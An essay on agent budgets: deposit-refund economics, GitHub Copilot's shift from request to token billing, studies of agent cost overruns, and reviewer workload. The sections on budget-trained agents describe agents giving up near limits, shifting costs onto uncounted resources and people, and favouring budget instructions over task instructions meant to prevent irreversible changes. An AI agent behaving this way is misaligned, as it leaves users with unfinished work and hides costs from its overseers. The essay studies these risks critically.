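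### Charging at the shop and refunding at the kerb

The textbook remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the harm, but dumping is hard to tax because it involves no recorded transaction. *Garbage, Recycling, and Illicit Burning or Dumping* (Fullerton and Kinnaman, 1993) shows that a government can get the same result without observing dumping. The government taxes goods when people buy them and pays a rebate when they recycle the waste or put it out for collection. This is a deposit-refund system like the one for returnable bottles, extended to everything people buy.

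In this invented example, a bag of rubbish costs other people $1 if the city collects it, 20 cents if the household recycles it and $5 if someone dumps it in the woods. The household values the trouble of sorting the bag for recycling at 30 cents and the trouble of driving it to the woods at 50 cents. Putting it out for collection is no trouble. The city can charge $1 a bag at the kerb, or it can take a $5 deposit when people buy the goods and refund it, minus the cost to other people, when the bag is collected or recycled.

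| Cost to the household | $1 bag charge | $5 deposit with refund |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | $1.00 | $5.00 − $4.00 = $1.00 |
| Recycled | $0.30 | $5.00 − $4.80 + $0.30 = $0.50 |
| Dumped | $0.50 | $5.00 + $0.50 = $5.50 |

Under the bag charge, a household whose rubbish cannot be recycled saves 50 cents by dumping it, and other people bear $5 of harm instead of $1. Under the deposit, dumping costs the household $4.50 more than collection. Every figure in the last column equals the full cost to society, including trouble, so the household's cheapest choice is also the best one overall.

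The household pays the deposit whatever it does with the bag, so only the refund affects its choice between collection and dumping. In this example, free collection with no refund is enough to stop the dumping, because putting the bag out is less trouble than driving to the woods. A larger refund matters for people who find proper disposal difficult. Someone who needs $3 worth of time to reach the nearest collection point would dump the bag if there were no refund, because dumping takes only 50 cents' worth of trouble. With the $4 refund, proper disposal costs that person $4.00 in total and dumping costs $5.50.

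The deposit is needed because a refund on its own would pay people $4 for every bag they threw away, which would make wasteful goods too cheap. Fullerton and Wolverton (2000), in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System*, explain that the refund encourages clean disposal, while the deposit acts as a tax that corrects the price of the goods. Nobody has to catch people who dump waste, because anyone who wants the refund has to show that the waste arrived where it should. Shifting the burden of proof in this way might also suit AI agents whose demands on other people are hard to observe.

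The best kerbside charge can therefore be negative, meaning that households are paid. Kinnaman (1996), in *Garbage, Recycling, and Economic Incentives*, adds that if the ideal payment is close to the cost of collecting their rubbish, free collection is a sensible approximation and saves the expense of billing. Charlottesville had roughly this system until 1992, except that city taxes funded it instead of a tax on the goods. Calcott and Walls, in *Policies to Encourage Recycling and "Design for Environment"*, similarly recommend a simple disposal charge where dumping is not a concern and a deposit-refund where it might be.

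Deposits also have problems. Fullerton and Wolverton warn that people might steal others' waste to claim a large refund. Setting the deposit also requires an estimate of the harm from dumping, which depends on where the item would have ended up. Fullerton and Kinnaman (2024), in *The Economics of Recycling Heterogeneity*, say a perfect system would need a separate rate for each of many thousands of products. For ordinary cans, bottles and newspapers, they estimate that setting the right tax on each material would gain about 16 cents per household per year, which is less than the cost of posting one letter to explain the rules.

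Car batteries are a better fit. A driver with a dead battery has to go to the shop for a new one anyway, and gets a discount for handing in the old one. The system costs almost nothing to run, and Americans recycle more than 90% of their car batteries.

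## Budgets in requests: GitHub Copilot, 2025–2026

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, began enforcing a monthly allowance of "premium requests" on paid plans for Copilot, its AI coding assistant, on 18 June 2025. One prompt used one request, however much work it started, just as Charlottesville's stickers counted bags, whatever people had packed into them. But a rubbish bag can hold only so much, while the allowance did not limit how much work a prompt could start. Agents did more and more work per prompt, mostly at GitHub's expense, until GitHub replaced the unit on 1 June 2026.

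### How premium requests worked

The $10-a-month Pro plan came with 300 premium requests and the $39 Pro+ plan with 1,500. Unused requests expired at the end of the month, and extra ones cost 4 cents each. Someone who ran out could still use the weaker models included in the plan.

Stronger models used more requests per prompt, according to a fixed multiplier for each model. GitHub said that a prompt to an advanced reasoning model could use 5 or 20 requests. At 20, the Pro allowance covered 15 prompts a month. The multiplier depended on the model, not on how long it ran. GitHub counted only the prompts a user sent, not the agent's own actions, such as tool calls.

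### From model calls to sessions

Copilot's coding agent works in the background on GitHub's machines and proposes its changes as a pull request, a set of edits for someone to review. When it launched in May 2025, every call it made to the model counted as a request, and GitHub put the average at 30 to 50 per task. At that rate, a Pro subscriber's monthly allowance covered six to ten tasks. At the price of extra requests, each task would have cost $1.20 to $2.00.

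Users objected. In a GitHub community thread titled *Copilot Agent has getting very expensive*, one said the agent inside the code editor had produced the same result for six requests, and that they intended to go back to it. The editor's agent also called a model many times, but GitHub counted only the prompts, so switching would move the work to model calls that the budget did not count.

On 10 July GitHub (2025) cut the price to one request per session, regardless of how many files the agent changed or how complex the task was. It described the new price as simpler and more predictable and told customers they could delegate "up to 20x more tasks". A task with 40 model calls now cost 4 cents instead of $1.60.

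The number of calls is a rough measure of work, since a longer task needs more of them, whereas the number of sessions only measures how often someone starts the agent. Billing by session did let customers know the price before they began, which is useful when token use varies so widely between runs. GitHub took over the risk of that variation from its customers.

Longer sessions still used more of one metered resource, machine time. The agent ran on GitHub Actions, a service that rents out machines by the minute, and its minutes came out of an allowance shared with the account's other automated jobs. A long session could therefore leave fewer minutes for the team's tests. But machine minutes are a poor measure of the model's cost, because the model runs elsewhere and is billed by the token.

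GitHub's later rules also charged one request for each comment a user sent to steer the agent during a session. Correcting the agent therefore used as many requests as starting a new session, while letting it continue for another hour used none. This gave users who wanted to save requests a reason to supervise the agent less.

### One price for very different amounts of work

After June 2026 users could see what their prompts cost at token prices, in AI Credits worth one cent each. Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* and nocode.tech collected examples:

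| One prompt | AI Credits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A "run-of-the-mill query" | 15 | $0.15 |
| Building a Minesweeper game with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model | 94 | $0.94 |
| A complex prompt | 171 | $1.71 |
| The most expensive single request | 822 | $8.22 |

Each of these would have cost 4 cents at the standard rate under the old system. Measured in dollars, the last used 55 times as much computing as the first. Some users may have chosen models with higher multipliers, but even a multiplier of 20 would have brought the old price of the last one to only 80 cents. Most of the examples come from users complaining about the cost, so they are probably not typical.

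A better set of multipliers would not have solved this. GitHub had to set the multiplier before a session began, when nobody could know how long the session would be. Even the models forecast their own token use badly. GitHub did raise the multipliers in June 2026 for subscribers who had paid for a year in advance and so kept the old unit. It also set the price of an automated code review at 13 requests, or 52 cents. That may match the cost of an average review, but subscribers still pay the same for a review of ten changed lines as for a review of ten thousand.

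Billing by request also gave users no reason to stop. Once a session was under way, another hour of work was free to them, so it was worth having even if it was worth only a few cents and cost GitHub several dollars. Billing by request can work tolerably well when every request leads to about the same amount of work, as with short questions in a chat window, but it fails when the work per request can grow a hundredfold and the person who decides how much to ask for does not pay for the growth.

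### What users did and what agents did

Most of the uncounted work was normal for a coding agent, which is supposed to read files, run tests and try again. GitHub's rules exempted those actions. Some agents also start subordinate agents to handle parts of a task, and the original prompt covered their work too. The agents did not need to know that requests were counted, so the case provides little evidence about whether agents economise. Users saved money because of the product's design and the billing rule.

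Users could deliberately increase that saving by writing one long specification and leaving the agents to carry it out. One developer described subagents working for days and producing tens of thousands of lines of code from a single 12-cent prompt. This broke no rule, and GitHub had advertised a fixed price for tasks of any complexity.

In early 2026 a user went further, in issue 292452 on the public tracker for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The issue's title included the phrase "unlimited free premium requests". Gallagher explains in *How VS Code Copilot Chat Premium Features Leak into Subagents* that a user could have a subordinate agent do the work on a premium model while paying the rate of a cheaper or free one. Copilot based the charge on the model that received the prompt, so even the premium model's multiplier no longer applied.

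Gallagher leaves open whether this is a vulnerability or a fault in the billing logic. Nobody altered the counter, so it is closer to putting one sticker on an oversized rubbish can than to tampering with a meter, though the user who set it up plainly meant to avoid the charge. Charging the user who sent the prompt for each subordinate agent's use, at the rate of the model that agent used, would close the gap.

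GitHub's stated reasons for no longer budgeting in requests concern long sessions and parallel sessions, both of which were ordinary use. The bypass was therefore probably not the cause.

### From requests to tokens

GitHub first tried adding a second budget. On 20 April 2026 it paused new sign-ups for its individual paid plans and tightened their usage limits (GitHub, 2026). These limits applied per session and per week and depended on tokens and the model's multiplier, so a user could reach one with plenty of requests left. The weekly limit was a response to long, parallel requests. GitHub wrote that it had become common for "a handful of requests to incur costs that exceed the plan price". Two requests as large as the 822-credit one would have cost more than the price of the Pro plan.

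The programmer Simon Willison pointed out at the time that because GitHub charged per request, agent work that used many tokens cut into its margins. Windsurf, a rival coding tool, had abandoned a similar system the month before.

The replacement followed on 27 April (Foley, 2026). GitHub explained that hours of unattended work by an agent could cost a user no more than one short question. It said it had absorbed much of the rising cost of running the models and could not keep doing so. Light users had also helped to cover that cost, since someone who asked a few questions a month paid the same $10 as someone who ran agents all day.

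From 1 June, Copilot charged for input, output and cached tokens at each model's published rates. Subscriptions cost the same as before and included a monthly credit, which GitHub first set at $10 for Pro and $39 for Pro+, then raised to $15 and $70 by the launch. Users who ran out had to buy more credit or stop, because they could no longer fall back on a cheaper model.

GitHub switched from counting one request per session to counting tokens in less than eleven months. It could switch because it paid for the uncounted resource, saw its costs rise and controlled the unit it counted. A volunteer who reviews code written by someone else's agent can do none of this.

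### The same usage at two prices

In May, GitHub let customers see what their April usage would have cost in credits. *Copilot's Flat Rate Dies June 1* (2026) gathered three comparisons from press coverage:

| Old cost | New cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $39.07 | $902.72 | 23 |
| $29 | about $750 | 26 |
| $50 | about $3,000 | 60 |

Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes* includes even higher claims. These figures are estimates, and people with shocking ones were the most likely to post them. GitHub's *April reports are now available to prepare for usage-based billing* (2026) warned that the data might contain duplicate entries for the last week of April, which would inflate the totals, and that some code reviews were missing, which would lower them. GitHub called the report "a directional signal" and not a recalculated bill. The new prices are also what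 customers pay for tokens, which may be more than GitHub spent on the computing. Errors of this kind could change a ratio of 23 noticeably, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

David Ramel, a journalist who pays for Pro himself, described his first day under the new billing in Visual Studio Magazine's *Slammed by Copilot Usage-Based Billing on Day 1* (2026). His article-formatting agent stopped working properly on 1 June, and he spent hours asking Copilot to repair it. According to Copilot's reading of his history, he had 40 exchanges that day, 32 of them in one session that touched 31 files. He used 1,227 of his 1,500 monthly credits, or 82%. At the standard rate, 40 prompts would have used about 13% of the old monthly allowance.

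Copilot projected a bill of $180 for the month, assuming every day went as badly. Ramel was not exploiting anything. He wrote that he had no idea what the agent was doing while it ran command after command. Under request-based billing, that work would not have appeared on his bill, and he would not have known about it.

Many users threatened to cancel. Some may have found a cheaper rival, but others were probably using Copilot for work they valued at less than its token price. If so, budgeting by request moved a cost from users to GitHub and also led to computing that nobody would have bought at full price.

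### What credits leave out

Inline code completions and suggestions for the next edit remained unlimited on paid plans. GitHub still metered machine time separately. From June, an automated code review used credits for the model and Actions minutes for the machine, so a customer who watches only credits still misses part of the bill.

Neither meter counts people's time. When Ramel asked how to spend less, Copilot drafted a prompt that limited the agent to one editing pass and one quality check, and told it not to ask exploratory questions unless it was stuck. Some of these limits would remove waste. But the editor now has to find any mistake that a second check would have caught, and the credit count would show only the saving.

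The switch to credits also gave GitHub less reason to prevent unnecessary token use, because customers now pay for those tokens, whereas GitHub paid for them under requests. Some users told Ars Technica's reporter or wrote online that Copilot's automatic model selection had picked expensive models for very simple questions. On 28 September GitHub (2026) raised the default effort of its code reviews from "Lite" to "Balanced" for every customer who had not chosen a level. Customers pay for the more thorough reviews, which may be worth the money because they can save human reviewers' time.

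Companies have also had less credit since a promotional allowance ended on 31 August, as DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026) reported. The included monthly credit fell from $30 to $19 for each Business user and from $70 to $39 for each Enterprise user, while subscription prices stayed the same. Companies can pool this credit across their staff, so one heavy user can exhaust it for everyone. Administrators can prevent that by capping each user's total consumption, an option GitHub (2026) introduced along with the credits.

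Charging for each token still leaves open whose budget should be charged. By default, a code review uses the credit of the member it is associated with, and fails if that credit has run out. In October, GitHub gave companies the option of charging the organisation that owns the code instead (*Copilot code review*, 2026). Members whose own credit is used have a reason to skip automated reviews near the end of the month, which leaves more for their colleagues to check. When the organisation pays, they have no reason to skip a review, even for changes too small to need one.

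## Budgets in tokens and money: spending that goes uncounted

After GitHub switched to token billing, users could no longer pay four cents for a prompt that started several dollars' worth of computing. A token or dollar meter can still miss part of what an agent costs. It may record spending too late to stop it, undercount it, or leave out resources the work depends on, such as rented machines and the people who check the results.

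### How agents overrun their budgets

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which AI agents ran up unexpected costs. Khan searched the public issue trackers of popular agent-building projects on GitHub that either offered a budget setting or had an issue about runaway costs. Searches for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway" produced 167 candidates, and Khan kept 110 of them, from 21 projects. Users reported 63 of these as incidents. The other 47 are mostly feature requests and maintainers' admissions that a budget control was missing or broken.

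A second person classified the entries independently and agreed with Khan on 89% of them. They disagreed most about whether a complaint was an incident or a request for a new feature, so the figure of 63 depends partly on how one separates the two.

Khan's catalogue is a convenience sample. Khan chose projects partly because they had budget problems, and left out closed products such as the coding tool Cursor and anything companies did not disclose. The catalogue is good evidence that overruns recur in separately built systems, but not of how common they are. In a rougher check of 20 popular agent projects, chosen without regard to budgets, Khan found similar reports in 12. Khan also remarks that nobody in the catalogued cases prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, but this is to be expected because the catalogue collects overruns that happened.

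Khan sorted all 110 entries, not only the 63 incidents, into eight groups by cause:

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing step | 27 |
| Costs that the operator cannot see properly | 22 |
| A growing record that the model keeps re-reading | 13 |
| Storage that multiplies costs | 13 |
| A missing or unreliable budget control | 12 |
| Several agents spending at once | 11 |
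| Settings that the software silently ignores | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflate token use | 6 |

The grouping is rough because many incidents have more than one cause. The second person's group assignments agreed only moderately with Khan's.

One user unintentionally spent about $2,150, the largest loss. Another user spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the part of Claude Code that compresses a long record. In the agent framework Mastra, a component that keeps track of the agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in a single model call.

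These incidents are not displacement, because the money eventually appeared on someone's bill. The agents used a resource that was counted, but nothing checked the count against a limit soon enough.

### Limits that act too late

Some agent frameworks limit how many steps an agent may take, and operators treat this as a limit on cost. Khan tested several systems on a task that kept failing and restarting, with a cap of about half a cent. Step limits let agents overshoot the cap by up to 1,395%, because a step limit doesn't restrict the size of each step. Copilot's premium requests had the same weakness.

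Two other tools tracked dollars but checked the total only after each model call, so they let through the call that broke the cap. To refuse that call in advance, a tool must estimate its cost, and a safe estimate has to be high. Khan's default method set aside an average of 6.2 times the actual cost. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a 5-cent cap, Khan's software completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and stopped with nearly a fifth of the money unspent.

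A cap is harder to enforce when several agents spend from the same budget at once. Khan had three agents share a budget of 60 units, with a unit worth a thousandth of a cent. Each agent needed to make one call. The software estimated that a call would cost 31 units, but it cost 23.

The first agent checked that 31 was below the limit of 60 and sent its request. The simple counter stayed at zero until the reply arrived, so the other two agents made the same check and sent theirs. Together they spent 69 units. To prevent this, a system can reserve the money before each call, using a lock that lets only one agent touch the counter at a time, or divide the budget in advance.

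| How the agents shared the budget | Budget | Agents that worked | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated counter | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A fifth version, a lock written in another programming language, also never overshot. Khan's remedy is a library in the language Rust that rejects the uncoordinated version before the program can run.

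Khan set the model to reply in nearly the same way every time, so the 30 runs are close to one run repeated, and the contrast between 30 and 0 is weaker statistical evidence than it looks. The uncoordinated counter overshoots whenever three calls together exceed the budget. With a budget of 70 units, it would have passed every time despite having the same fault.

Counting only overshoots also leaves out the work that went undone in the versions that enforced the budget. When three agents split 60 units equally, each got 20, which was too little for a single call, so none of them did anything. The lock let only one agent run, although the budget was enough for two. Someone may still have to do the work that the software blocked, and the budget doesn't count that person's time.

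### Tokens that the customer cannot count

Even a well-coordinated counter is only as accurate as the figures it receives. Khan estimates that hidden reasoning can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible text, so a customer who budgets from the length of the answers can greatly underestimate token use. OpenAI counts reasoning towards a customer's output limit, so Khan's claim that the limit does not bound reasoning is not true of every provider. The customer still has to accept the provider's count, because only the provider sees the reasoning tokens.

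The token count can be missing or wrong. If a customer cancels a reply halfway through, the message with its token count may never arrive. Users of the framework Pydantic AI have reported several faults in the usage figures that agents receive.

Khan simulated how errors in reported costs affect a 2-cent cap, with 1,000 sessions for each level of error. When the reported costs were correct, no session overspent. When the provider reported half of the true cost, 666 sessions overspent. When it reported a fifth, every session overspent, by 138% on average. In that last case, checking the true bill after every three calls reduced the average overspend to 23%, although 593 sessions still went over the cap.

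These errors differ from meter tampering because the agent does not cause them. They matter for displacement because the meter undercounts some uses of the counted resource. An operator who compares two ways of working by their recorded use could therefore choose the worse one, even if no work had moved to anyone else.

### What research budgets include

Researchers who study agents on a budget have to decide which resources the budget counts. In *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026), agents had to answer the same kind of question about millions of items, such as whether a product matches a shopper's search. Asking a large model about each item would have cost far too much. Each agent had 10 hours, 5 million tokens and a powerful graphics processor (GPU), and could train a small model or write a program to do the work.

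Their token budget covers the agent's own thinking and any calls it makes to the model it runs on. It counts an output token as two fresh input tokens and a cached token as a tenth of a fresh input token. The ratios between market prices can be quite different. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, the same 5-million-token budget would cost $10 if the agent used only cached tokens, $40 if it used only fresh input and $100 if it used only output. Two agents could therefore use up the same budget and have bills that differ by a factor of ten.

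GPU time is limited but has no price in Sonthalia and colleagues' cost formula, which counts only tokens. Running a trained small model over millions of items therefore adds nothing to the calculated cost. The exercise is meant to replace tokens with GPU time, and the researchers supplied the GPU themselves, so they did not shift the cost onto anyone else. But leaving GPU time out of the formula can change which agent looks cheap.

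On the shopping task, Claude Opus 5 cost $26.28 and GLM 5.3 Flash, a small Chinese model, cost $0.83, a ratio of 32 to 1. Their scores were similar, at 0.499 and 0.472 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the GPU rents for $1.50 an hour and both agents use it for all ten hours, the totals become $41.28 and $15.83, and the ratio falls to less than 3 to 1. Counting the GPU has less effect on the headline saving. Sonthalia and colleagues estimate that asking Opus 5 about every item would have cost $17,273, so the Opus 5 agent's solution was 657 times cheaper by their count and would still be more than 400 times cheaper with the GPU included. That solution kept about 82% of the model's ordinary score.

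The agents could use the internet freely, but only through a proxy, a server that recorded their requests and blocked pages containing the answers to prevent cheating. The proxy's log could also show how much traffic each agent sent to other people's websites, but that traffic did not reduce the agent's budget.

*Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that automatically improve the instructions and control software around a fixed model. One run of the paper's own method on a set of software-calling tasks cost $103 counting only the calls of the model doing the tasks, and $142 when the count included a second model that proposed the improvements. Costs from different studies therefore can't be meaningfully compared without knowing which calls each study included.

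Zhao and colleagues state that both of their figures leave out human review, infrastructure, the cost of serving customers and the final evaluation, and they warn that the figures do not measure the full cost of deployment. They also recommend that people review and test the generated control software before release. At the dollar a minute assumed for the reviewer in the bug example, 1 hour and 43 minutes of review would cost as much as the full $103.

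Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of this research, propose a wider record. Each event in an agent's run gets three separate entries:

C(e) = (r, m, ρ)

Here r is the resources used, m is the money spent and ρ is the risk. The entries are separate because one does not predict another. Deleting a customer's files takes very few tokens and may be impossible to undo, while reading them could take the same number of tokens and do no harm. Liu and Li also note that raw token counts understate the resources an agent uses, because long records occupy memory on the provider's machines and slow each step.

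They call a run misaligned if some feasible alternative achieves at least as much at a lower cost, or more at the same cost. This definition works well for waste, such as an unnecessary second reading of a file. It is less useful for displacement, where one entry falls and another rises. Neither route in the bug example uses less of every resource, so ranking them still requires an exchange rate between resources. Keeping the entries separate only postpones choosing that rate, but it does keep the increase visible to someone looking only for a smaller token bill.

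### Training agents to stay within a budget

Stating a budget gives most agents only a weak incentive to save, but training can strengthen it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that an agent operates by writing code. The budget was in tokens, steps or API calls (requests to the apps), and after every step the agent saw how much remained.

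Lamb and colleagues compared ten ways of including the budget in the score, in four families:

- **Hard boundaries** act only at the limit. *Trunc* stops the attempt there. *Gate* lets it continue but gives no credit for an attempt that overspends, and *Gate-Neg* gives −1.
- **Pressure within the budget** lowers the score before the limit. *Linear-Cost* deducts an amount proportional to spending from the first token or step, and *Sigmoid* deducts along a smooth curve.
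- **Gradual penalties** begin at the limit and grow with the size of the overspend. These are *Sigmoid-Gate*, *Linear-Mag* and *Exp-Mag*.
- **Learned prices** adjust during training. *Rate* charges more for overspending at budgets where the agent overspends often. *Dual* combines such a price with a penalty for the size of the overspend.

The table gives the scores, calculated from the scoring formulas, for a successful attempt that used half its budget and for one that used 150%. The last column shows how many percentage points fewer tasks each method solved within budget, on average, than the best method at the same budget.

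| Method | Score at 50% of budget | Score at 150% of budget | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | 1 | stopped at the limit | 7.56 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid | 0.73 | 0.27 | 4.31 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0.54 | 3.82 |
| Linear-Mag | 1 | 0.75 | 14.01 |
| Exp-Mag | 1 | 0.37 | 4.32 |
| Rate | 1 | 0 to 1 | 7.46 |
| Dual | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.92 |

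The better methods clearly beat the models with no extra training, which solved only 37% and 19% of tasks within a 36-step budget. These methods also beat training on task success alone, which taught the agents little about staying within a limit. The gains carried over to budgets and tasks that the agents had not seen in training.

The choice of family mattered less than the choice of method within it, since the third family contains both a good method and the worst one. Small differences in the last column mean little because most results come from a single training run, and when Lamb and colleagues repeated Linear-Mag, the runs differed by around ten percentage points at some budgets.

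Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most often, but agents completed fewer tasks. It ranks a failure within budget above a success that overspends, so an agent near its limit does better to give up. The user then has to finish the task or pay for another attempt. No method kept agents within budget every time, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

The families also differ in that Gate acts as a cap and Linear-Cost as a price. Under Gate, an agent that is sure to finish within budget gains nothing by saving more tokens. Under Linear-Cost, every token saved raises the score, even when the budget is generous. By the argument about caps and prices, agents trained with Linear-Cost should therefore move work onto uncounted resources in more situations. Linear-Cost did not offset that risk by completing more tasks than Gate.

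### Do agents that economise shift their costs?

Lamb and colleagues' results include one sign that agents used an uncounted resource to save a counted one. When the budget counted steps but not API calls, agents trained on the budget made more calls per step than agents trained only to succeed, which made about one whatever the budget. The agents trained on the budget made about 1.9 calls per step when allowed 10 steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 when allowed 32.

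Putting more calls into each step resembles the households in Charlottesville that packed their rubbish bags tighter, but it is weak evidence of displacement. Calls per step can rise while the total number of calls stays the same or falls. The instructions also told the agents to put several calls into one step, and training on the budget made them follow that advice more closely. Packing can also be sensible because it avoids unnecessary pauses.

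Combining calls may have a drawback that the step budget does not count, because an agent that sends several calls at once cannot look at the first result before making the second. In one of the test environments, the task instructions told agents to work in small pieces and make sure everything worked before any irreversible change, while the budget instructions told them to save steps by combining calls. An agent under pressure to save steps has a reason to follow the budget instructions over the task instructions.

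The token budget in this study counted only the tokens that the agent wrote, including its reasoning. It did not count the text that the apps returned, although re-reading such text can be the largest item on an agent's bill. An agent could use fewer counted tokens by printing a whole mailbox instead of writing code to filter it, but its operator would pay more because the agent would re-read the mailbox in every later step.

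None of the studies described here measured whether a tighter token budget makes agents run fewer tests, ask people for more help or send more work to outside services. Lamb and colleagues used simulated apps, so the agents had no real outsiders to burden. *EcoAgent-Bench* included calls to a person but put a price on them, so it tested how agents spend a budget, not how they treat people the budget leaves out. Malenfant's game comes closer, because one model protected another agent only when doing so raised its own payoff, but the game offered a choice between payoffs and had no task with a token budget.

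A direct experiment would give the same agents the same tasks under loose and tight token budgets, then record the tests the agents ran, the time reviewers spent and the requests that reached outside services. Until someone reports such an experiment, the claim that token budgets shift costs onto other people rests on theory, real-world cases and experiments on related questions.

### From token targets to token caps

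Within a few months, companies pushed their staff both to use more tokens and to use fewer. In early 2026, some treated high use as a sign of a good employee. Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded it, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year was not using $250,000 in tokens, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). As Goodhart's law would predict, workers competed to use the most tokens, and some firms ranked them on leaderboards (Constantin, *Tokenminimizing*, 2026). A token count measures use, not results, so an agent left running all night on a pointless task would raise an employee's rank just as an agent doing useful work would.

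Companies' AI bills grew even as tokens became cheaper. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the cost of tokens halved in the year to December 2025 while the number used grew by 450%, which would make the total bill 2.75 times as large. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year.

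By June, Uber had reportedly limited each employee to $1,500 of AI spending a month. AT&T restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, Meta began to limit spending and Amazon dropped its leaderboard. Uber's cap is probably too high to affect most developers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code costs less than $30 per active day for 90% of users, or under $600 over 20 working days. If Uber's staff resemble those users, the cap gives nine in ten of them no reason to save.

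How staff responded to the caps is much less clear than how they responded to the leaderboards. Someone who reaches a cap might drop work that wasn't worth its cost, which is what the company wants. They might also switch to a cheaper model, or have a colleague check the agent's work instead of the agent itself. All of these would lower the recorded spending.

Companies have also looked for software that automatically sends easy questions to cheaper models. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told the Associated Press that many users choose an expensive model even for writing emails. Moving those requests to a cheaper model simply saves money. Sending a harder task to a weak model also lowers the token bill, but an employee may then spend half an hour correcting the answer. At the dollar a minute assumed earlier, that time costs $30, more than most Claude Code users spend on tokens in a day.

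## Reviewers' and maintainers' time

Records of AI spending leave out the time people spend correcting a model's answers and, on a larger scale, the time they spend reviewing code. An agent can write a change for a dollar or two, but a person still has to work out what the change does, whether it is correct and whether the project wants it. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports about 25 million merged pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026. The time a person needs to review each one has hardly changed.

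Reviewers can also no longer rely on good writing as a sign of good work. In *Ignore the Writing*, a proposal about academic peer review, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers treated clear prose as a proxy for clear thinking because a polished manuscript used to signal months of work. Now that anyone can generate clear prose, reviewers have to examine the content to find out whether it has substance. Likewise, a neat pull request description is little evidence that anyone tested the change.

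An agent's budget rarely includes the reviewer's time, because the software that enforces the budget records only the exchanges between the agent and its model. Reviewers often work for another team or as volunteers, and don't bill for their time. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) proposes estimating the cost of agent-written software as the sum of tokens, infrastructure and human oversight, with a four-level score for how much oversight a task needs. El-Ramly has not yet tested the model on real projects.

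Checking the results of an AI scan can cost far more than the scan itself. In slides titled *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the programmer Daniel Stenberg quotes a calculation by the vendor Contrast Security for an AI scan of a large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, checking them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. A sensible team would skip many of the findings, but checking even a tenth of them would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

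### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

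The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI in their most cautious estimate, and the rest to company-wide changes.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining He and colleagues' percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests:

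| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but they approved most of the additional pull requests without comment or did not review them. The number that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

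The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that nothing was lost, because a revert happens only when someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the change. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. It is also possible that much of the earlier human review caught very little.

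This case is better described as a bottleneck, in which one stage of the work speeds up and the next cannot keep pace. Displacement is a poor description, at least for tokens, because the company set no limit on them and nobody had to save them. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

However, the company's target had the same gap as a token budget. A silent approval added as much to the count of merged pull requests as a careful review did, and took less time. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people paid for only one of two tasks will neglect the other, and careful review did become a smaller part of the work. But the reviewers' heavier workload alone could explain this, and the study has no comparable company without a target.

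He and colleagues also counted pull requests per reviewer, not minutes spent reviewing. Since a silent approval can take seconds, the time people spent reviewing may have much less than doubled. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. That is waiting time, and reviewers may have spent very little of it reading.

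### More code than releases

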